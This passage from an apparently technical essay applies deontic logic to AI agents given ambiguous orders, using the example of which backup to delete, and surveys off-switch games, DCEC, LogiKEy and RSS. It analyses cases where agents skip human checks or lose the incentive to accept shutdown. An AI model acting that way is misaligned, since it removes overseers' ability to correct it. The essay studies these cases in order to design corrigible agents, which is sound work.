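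When the agent is 99 percent sure that the principal meant A, *G* is 9.9 and *L* is 1. The advantage of waiting is then only 1, which is less than the value lost to the interruption, so the agent deletes A without asking.

#### Objections and replies

The argument assumes that the principal never makes a mistake. Suppose the agent is 99 percent sure about A, and the principal wrongly allows or wrongly stops the deletion with probability *e*. Even with no penalty for the interruption, waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.9*e*, while deleting A immediately is worth 8.9, so the agent stops waiting once *e* is above about 0.09. The more confident the agent is, the more reliable the principal has to be for the agent to wait.

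That confidence can also be misplaced. In 2018 Ryan Carey gave examples in which errors in a system's model of what people want remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. If a designer's model leaves out the possibility that the principal meant B, the agent becomes certain that the principal meant A, *L* falls to zero, and the agent gains nothing by waiting. Designers should give agents broad uncertainty and a realistic model of human error, but the agent's willingness to stop then depends on the part of the design that is hardest to check.

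*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Andrew Garber and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the human knows everything relevant to the decision. It shows that an agent may then avoid the human's check even when both are perfectly rational and want the same outcome. This can happen in the backups example. Suppose the agent has either a new or an old deletion tool, with equal probability, and only the agent knows which. The server is new with probability 0.9 and otherwise old, and only the principal knows which. The agent can ask for permission but cannot say which tool it has.

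| | New server | Old server |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | 10 | −10 |
| Old tool | −100 | 20 |

If the agent asks with either tool, the principal cannot tell which tool it has, and the plan is worth only 0.5 on average. The best plan is to ask only with the old tool and delete immediately with the new one. The principal can then infer the tool from the request. This plan is worth 5, although with the new tool the agent skips a check that would have stopped it one time in ten.

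The agent is arguably right to skip the check, since the principal would have chosen the same plan. Communication also removes the problem in this example, because always asking is worth 5.5 if the agent can name its tool. But Garber and colleagues found that communication does not always help, since a limited channel can make an agent defer less. A principal also cannot tell from the outside whether an agent skipped a check for good reasons or because it misjudged the situation.

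Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) addresses this by giving the agent several separate goals in a strict order of priority, rather than relying on uncertainty alone. Deference to people and keeping the off switch usable rank above the task, so no gain on the task can outweigh a failure to defer. The guarantee holds only if the agent has these goals in this order, which a designer still has to establish for a trained system.

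In the logic of commands, the principal can similarly order the agent to ask before any irreversible deletion whose target it had to infer, and to stop when told to. The program first removes every act that breaks such a command, then compares the expected values of the remaining acts. In the backup example, this rule lowers the value of the outcome by at most 2 when the agent's reading is right, and raises it by 108 when the agent was sure of A but the principal meant B.

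## Building the logic into software and testing it

Researchers have implemented logics of obligation in robots, in a proof assistant for legal texts and in a model of a self-driving car. These programs mostly start from formulas that a person has written, so they test the logic but not the translation of an instruction into it.

*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposes that robots perform only actions they can prove permissible in a deontic logic that people select. The designers choose an ethical code, write it as formulas, add facts about the robot's workplace, and encode everything for a theorem prover. A person can step in when the prover cannot settle a question. Bringsjord and colleagues prefer proof to testing because a program that passes every test can still fail on the next case.

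With the two backups, this rule, like checking permissions, prevents a wrong deletion but also rules out waiting. A designer who adopts the rule therefore has to add a norm that explicitly permits asking while an order is unclear.

### The deontic cognitive event calculus

The same group's main system is the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC). It extends the event calculus, a logic of events and their effects, with operators for perceiving, knowing, believing, saying, desiring, intending and being obliged. Its obligation operator takes an agent, a time, a condition and an action, so a single formula can express "if the principal ordered the deletion of A, the agent ought to delete A". In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) explain that the calculus defines its operators through rules of proof rather than possible worlds.

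Bringsjord and Giancola (2019), in *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, list the rules. The one that links obligation to intention has three premises:

1. The agent believes that the condition holds.
2. The agent believes that, under this condition, it ought to perform the act.
3. Under this condition, it really ought to perform the act.

The conclusion is that the agent knows it intends to perform the act. An agent in doubt believes neither C*a* nor C*b*, so the rule gives it no intention to delete anything. The third premise also blocks intentions based on a policy that does not exist. But the agent only has to believe the condition, so if it wrongly thinks the principal meant B, it will intend to delete B. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) uses a smaller calculus that drops the third premise and concludes only that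 the agent has the act as a goal.

Under another rule, if an agent intends an act, it perceives itself performing that act. *Tentacular Artificial Intelligence, and the Architecture Thereof, Introduced* (2018) acknowledges that this excludes agents that fail to carry out their intentions. A proof in DCEC that an agent will obey an order therefore partly assumes that the agent will obey.

#### The missing closure rules

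In DCEC, belief obeys inheritance and aggregation, so agents are logically omniscient. The list of rules has only one closure rule for obligation, which lets equivalent statements replace each other in the condition but not in the action. It omits inheritance, aggregation, necessitation and axiom D for obligation. An obligation to delete A therefore does not yield an obligation to delete A or B, and B(O*a* ∨ O*b*) does not yield BO(*a* ∨ *b*).

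Govindarajulu and Bringsjord claim that their operator blocks the standard list of contradictions in deontic logic. This is plausible because the calculus lacks many rules for obligation, but the result is less impressive for the same reason, since the calculus derives few obligations of any kind. For example, the designer has to enter "delete A" and "report it" separately. The operator's condition helps with policies, because an obligation to report if the agent has deleted something takes effect once the agent believes it has done so.

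Other designers keep the standard rules. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) adds obligation to the situation calculus, another logic of action, and counts φ as obligatory in a situation if φ is true in every situation "deontically accessible" from it. This definition has the same form as the possible-worlds clause for O, so inheritance and Ross's inference hold again.

#### The prover

A theorem prover for ordinary first-order logic can replace a name with any other name for the same thing, which can cause errors in statements about what an agent believes. Suppose A is the old backup, and the agent believes that it ought to delete the old backup. If the prover treats "believes" as an ordinary predicate, it can substitute "A" for "the old backup" and derive that the agent believes it ought to delete A, even if the agent doesn't know that A is the old backup.

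DCEC's prover, ShadowProver, avoids this as follows:

1. It replaces every formula that begins with a modal operator with a new atomic symbol, so that no substitution can reach inside.
2. It passes the result to a first-order prover.
3. If that finds no proof, it applies the rules for belief and obligation to the original formulas and adds the conclusions to the premises.
4. It repeats these steps until it proves the goal or has nothing to add.

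Govindarajulu and colleagues describe this as a sketch. They do not prove that the method is sound and complete or benchmark it against other provers, leaving both to future work.

#### How a small slip changes what doubt permits

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord applied the prover to trolley problems, using the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits an act with both good and bad effects. The act must not be forbidden, its benefits must clearly outweigh its harms, and the agent must not intend the harms or use them as a means.

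The paper's formula for "not forbidden" is backwards, because it is true when the program cannot prove that the act is permitted. It could be corrected to allow an act if the program cannot prove that the act is forbidden, or to allow it only if the program can prove that it is permitted. An agent that follows instructions needs the second correction, because the first again treats not knowing of a prohibition as permission.

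### Robots that turn down directives

Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz (2015), in *"Sorry, I Can't Do That"*, describe a robot that checks five conditions before it accepts a directive:

- **Knowledge:** does it know how to do this?
- **Capacity:** is it physically able to do it?
- **Goal priority and timing:** can it do it now?
- **Social role and obligation:** does its relationship to the speaker oblige it to do it?
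- **Normative permissibility:** would doing it violate a norm?

In one demonstration, a person told a small humanoid robot on a table to walk forward over the edge. The robot refused because there was no support ahead, but it agreed after the person promised to catch it. In another, it refused to walk into an obstacle. When the person told it to switch off its obstacle detection, it replied that the person was not authorized to order that.

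The fourth condition covers doubt about authority (*t* in the backup formulas), and the first two cover doubt about which act would carry out an order. None of the conditions covers whether the robot has understood what the speaker meant. "Delete the old backup" could meet all five on either reading, so an agent should work out which reading is meant before checking them. The promise to catch the robot also shows how easily new information can turn a refusal into consent. An agent that would delete a backup after hearing "I have another copy" needs grounds for believing the speaker. The demonstrations show that the mechanism works in the chosen situations, but they do not measure how often it errs.

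### Swapping one logic for another

DCEC commits its users to one set of rules. In 2020, Christoph Benzmüller, Xavier Parent and Leendert van der Torre presented LogiKEy, a framework that lets users compare several. It translates each logic into higher-order logic, which can express statements about functions and sets, and runs the result in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. A formula becomes a function that gives "true" or "false" for each world, and O takes one such function and returns another. The user determines the logic by defining O, which can be done by ideal worlds, as in standard deontic logic, or by a list, as in neighbourhood semantics.

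The user writes the rules and facts in one file, which imports the definition of O from a second file. To try another logic, the user changes the import and reruns the same questions. Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool searches for proofs, and Nitpick searches for countermodels. Sledgehammer should prove that O*a* implies O(*a* ∨ *b*) when O is defined using ideal worlds, and Nitpick should find a countermodel when O is defined using a list.

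A user who switches to a logic with an operator for conditional obligation may have to rewrite some rules. The translation treats formulas that are true at the same worlds as the same function, so truthmaker semantics, which distinguishes them, needs a different encoding.

#### The EU AI Act

Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, tested the framework on parts of the Act. Standard deontic logic was adequate for Article 5, which prohibits certain AI practices. Lawniczak also encoded the article in a logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones and described an imaginary AI system that met the conditions for a prohibition. Sledgehammer proved that the prohibition applied. When Lawniczak left out part of the description, Nitpick correctly found a counterexample.

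The Carmo-Jones logic also handles duties that arise when someone has violated another duty. For example, providers of high-risk AI systems must ensure that the systems comply with the Act, and must take corrective action if they don't. These rules resemble "keep B, but if you delete B, report it", and expressing them in standard deontic logic can produce a contradiction. In the Carmo-Jones logic, Nitpick confirmed that the premises were consistent, and Sledgehammer derived the duty that follows a violation.

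Duties that fall on particular agents were harder. Lawniczak tried three encodings:

| Encoding | Result |
|---|---|
| A stit logic with time and obligation | Sledgehammer proved most of the axioms, but Nitpick found no model, so nothing confirmed that they are consistent |
| The Carmo-Jones logic with a separate obligation operator for each type of agent | It handled duties after a violation, and Nitpick found models with up to two worlds |
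| The Carmo-Jones logic with one operator that takes the agent as an input | It was more flexible but struggled with duties after a violation, and Nitpick found no model with more than one world |

A model with a single world cannot represent doubt, because its agent can consider only that world possible. Lawniczak notes that the Act also depends on beliefs, since a provider must act if it "considers" a system non-compliant. The experiments did not cover belief, so they do not show how well these tools handle B and O together.

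### What Intel's driving rules imply

Formalization can also reveal problems in the rules themselves. Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that would prevent all accidents if every car followed them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translated four of the six RSS rules into Horty's stit logic, in which an agent ought to see to it that φ if every optimal act guarantees φ.

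| Rule | Formal version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do not hit someone from behind | The car ought to ensure that it has no such collision | The duty lapses when a collision is unavoidable |
| 2. Do not cut in recklessly | The car ought to ensure that any cut-in is not reckless | They report no unwanted consequence |
| 3. Right-of-way is given, not taken | The car ought to ensure that it does not proceed unless everyone gives way | A car that cannot stop ought to make everyone else give way |
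| 4. Be careful where visibility is limited | None | Too vague to formalize |
| 5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another | None | Too vague to formalize |
| 6. You need not wait forever for a perfect gap | The car may refrain from waiting for one | It becomes a permission, where an earlier version had an obligation |

Whether a car breaks Rule 6 can depend on how the rule is translated into logic. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, had paraphrased it as "you *should* not wait forever" and made it an obligation. A car that waits forever violates this earlier formula but not the later one.

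#### Making everyone else give way

Rule 3 has its unwanted consequence because "the car does not take the right-of-way" is equivalent to "the car does not proceed, or everyone gives way to it". Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that if an agent ought to ensure that φ or ψ holds, and φ is false in every possible future, then it ought to ensure ψ. So a car that is sliding on a wet road and cannot avoid proceeding ought to ensure that everyone gives way, which is unreasonable because it does not control the other drivers.

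They replace the formula with "whenever nobody has granted the car right-of-way, it does not proceed", and add a duty for all the cars as a group to grant right-of-way to someone. But the new formula is equivalent to "the car has right-of-way or does not proceed", so the same proof shows that the car ought to ensure that it has right-of-way while it slides. In this logic, an obligation requires an act that guarantees its content. The conclusion therefore fails only if the car has no such act, and then the rule is not in force at all while the car slides.

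A second formula they give for rule 1 suggests a better repair. It requires the car to refrain from *deliberately* causing a collision, where an agent does something deliberately only if its act guarantees the result and the result was avoidable. Rule 3 could similarly require the car to refrain from deliberately taking the right-of-way, so that a sliding car would comply.

#### Helping to cause other people's accidents

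The other unwanted consequence comes from a principle behind the rules, that a car is responsible only for accidents between itself and others. Suppose a car brakes repeatedly, and the driver behind does the same and is hit by a third car. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas argue that RSS permits this:

1. Let φ be an accident between two other cars that our car can help to bring about.
2. To refrain from causing φ is to see to it deliberately that one does not deliberately cause φ.
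3. RSS treats accidents between other cars as none of our car's concern, so the car may refrain from refraining.
4. In stit logic, refraining from refraining from something is equivalent to doing it.
5. So the car may cause the accident.

Step 3 is questionable, because a rule that assigns no responsibility for an act does not thereby permit it, just as the lack of a known ban on deleting A does not permit deleting it. Rule 5, which they left out, might even require the car to prevent such accidents. The formula also doesn't fully cover the example, because in stit logic an agent causes φ only if its act *guarantees* φ, and braking usually only makes an accident more likely. Still, the derivation shows a real gap in RSS. Its designers need to decide what duties a car has toward drivers whose accidents it can influence.

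#### Checking a controller's obligations

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also wrote a program that determines whether a controller has an obligation to ensure a given condition φ. The controller is a network of states and actions, with a number on each transition that measures the transition's desirability. For each action available at the start, the program computes the best and worst total value that could follow. It discards any action whose best value is below the worst value of another, then checks whether all the remaining actions guarantee φ.

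They tested a published controller that merges onto a highway and leaves it again. Because another driver could always hit the car, it had no obligation to avoid collisions forever, except in a state where it had already given up entering the highway. They then added a second car to the model and gave yielding a high value. This obligated the original car to avoid a collision in the next step at the point where it could yield. When they changed the values so that not yielding was also optimal, that obligation disappeared, and the car gained permission to drive aggressively. In another test, giving polite cruising a high value removed an ambulance's permission to leave the highway early.

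This system derives obligations from the numbers, without anyone having to issue a command. For an agent with a principal, the check can therefore show only whether the designer's numbers match the principal's orders. The check also determines which obligations the controller has, but not whether it fulfils them.

### A test list for the backup example

A designer can use the two backups as a first test for any implementation. The agent starts with these beliefs:

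- The principal has authority (*t*) and commanded either *a* or *b*, but not both.
- The bridge principle turns a command into an obligation.
- The agent ought to keep the backup that the principal did not mean.
- On either reading, the agent ought to report what it deletes (*r*).

| Formula | Wanted result | Fault if the result is different |
|---|---|---|
| B(O*a* ∨ O*b*) | derivable | The program ignores unclear orders, or lacks the bridge |
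| B(O¬*a* ∨ O¬*b*) | derivable | Nothing protects the other backup, so deleting both looks like success |
| BO*r* | derivable | The program cannot find duties that both readings share |
| BO*a*; BO*b* | not derivable | It chooses a reading without evidence |
| BP*a*; BP*b* | not derivable | It treats silence, or an "or", as permission |
| BC(*a* ∨ *b*) | not derivable | It records an offer of free choice that the principal never made |
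| BO(*a* ∨ *b*) | not derivable, if a planner receives obligations one at a time | Inheritance gives the planner an unsafe goal |
| BO*a* and BP*a*, after the principal answers "A" | derivable | It stores the answer as a second command, or keeps the other reading open |
| BO*x* for an unrelated *x*, after the orders "delete A" and "keep A" | not derivable | Conflicting orders make everything obligatory |

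Before running the tests, the designer should use a model finder to confirm that the starting beliefs are consistent. Any formula follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent set passes every test that requires a derivation. The designer needs a countermodel to show that a formula is *not* derivable, because a prover can run out of time even when a derivation exists. The four-world model, with *r* true at the ideal worlds, is a countermodel for BO*a*, BO*b*, BP*a* and BP*b*.

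Standard deontic logic fails the tests for BO(*a* ∨ *b*) and for conflicting orders. The listed rules of DCEC fail a different test because they lack axiom D. They cannot derive "the agent may delete A" from "the agent ought to delete A", so the designer has to enter the permission separately.

These tests cover the formulas but not the program that acts on them. The designer should also connect the agent to a simulated server, send the agent the instruction "Delete the old backup", and check that both backups are still there when the agent asks its question.

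### How hard the checks are

How much computation a check needs depends mostly on whether the program evaluates a formula in a given model or searches all possible models. In the table, an NP-complete problem has positive answers that are easy to verify, but nobody knows a method for solving it that is always fast. A PSPACE-complete problem needs only a moderate amount of memory, but most computer scientists think it is even harder.

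| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Evaluate a formula of B and O in a given finite model | Time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula |
| Decide whether some model satisfies a formula of KD45, for one agent | NP-complete |
| Decide the same for standard deontic logic | PSPACE-complete |
| Find whether a controller has an obligation, by Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's method | Exponential in the length of the formula, but only linear in the size of the controller, apart from computing the best and worst values |
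| Find whether it has a conditional obligation | Also exponential in the number of steps that the condition covers |
| Decide what follows in full first-order or higher-order logic | Undecidable: no program always gives an answer |

The hard cases for standard deontic logic nest operators deeply, but the formulas in the backup example put at most one operator inside another. Joseph Halpern showed in 1995 that satisfiability for the basic modal logic K is NP-complete when the depth of nesting has a fixed limit. Current solvers handle many large NP-complete problems, and a model with four worlds is trivial for them.

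DCEC and LogiKEy allow statements about all backups or all users, so they fall in the last row. Their provers may search forever for a proof that does not exist. An agent that uses one of these provers needs a time limit and a safe action to take when time runs out, such as leaving the backups alone and asking its principal.

### Language models as translators

In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues did not expect machines to be able to work directly with natural language in the foreseeable future. Language models now can, so a designer could have one translate the principal's messages into formulas and have a prover reason from them. If the translation were wrong, the prover's conclusions would be unreliable even if its reasoning were correct.

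A search for experiments from 2025 and 2026 found none that measured how accurately language models translate instructions into formulas of belief and obligation, or how often they accept Ross's inference from an instruction. The closest work is *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), in which Kentaro Ozeki and colleagues compare how models reason about obligation with how they reason about what must be true. They report that models generally follow valid patterns but are inconsistent on some kinds of normative reasoning. Their study covers reasoning in English and does not test translation into formulas.

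An experiment could test translation with pairs of messages that are easy to confuse. If the server has two backups, "Delete the old backup" should become C*a* ∨ C*b*, while "Delete either backup" should become C(*a* ∨ *b*). The experimenter should compare formulas by what follows from them, since two correct translations may look different.

Testing a model on Ross's inference takes more care, because accepting the inference is correct under standard deontic logic. The experimenter should ask in separate sessions whether "you ought to delete A" implies "you ought to delete A or B", and whether someone who ought to delete A or B may choose which to delete. Either "yes" is defensible alone, but a model that answers "yes" to both can infer from an order to delete A that it may delete B.
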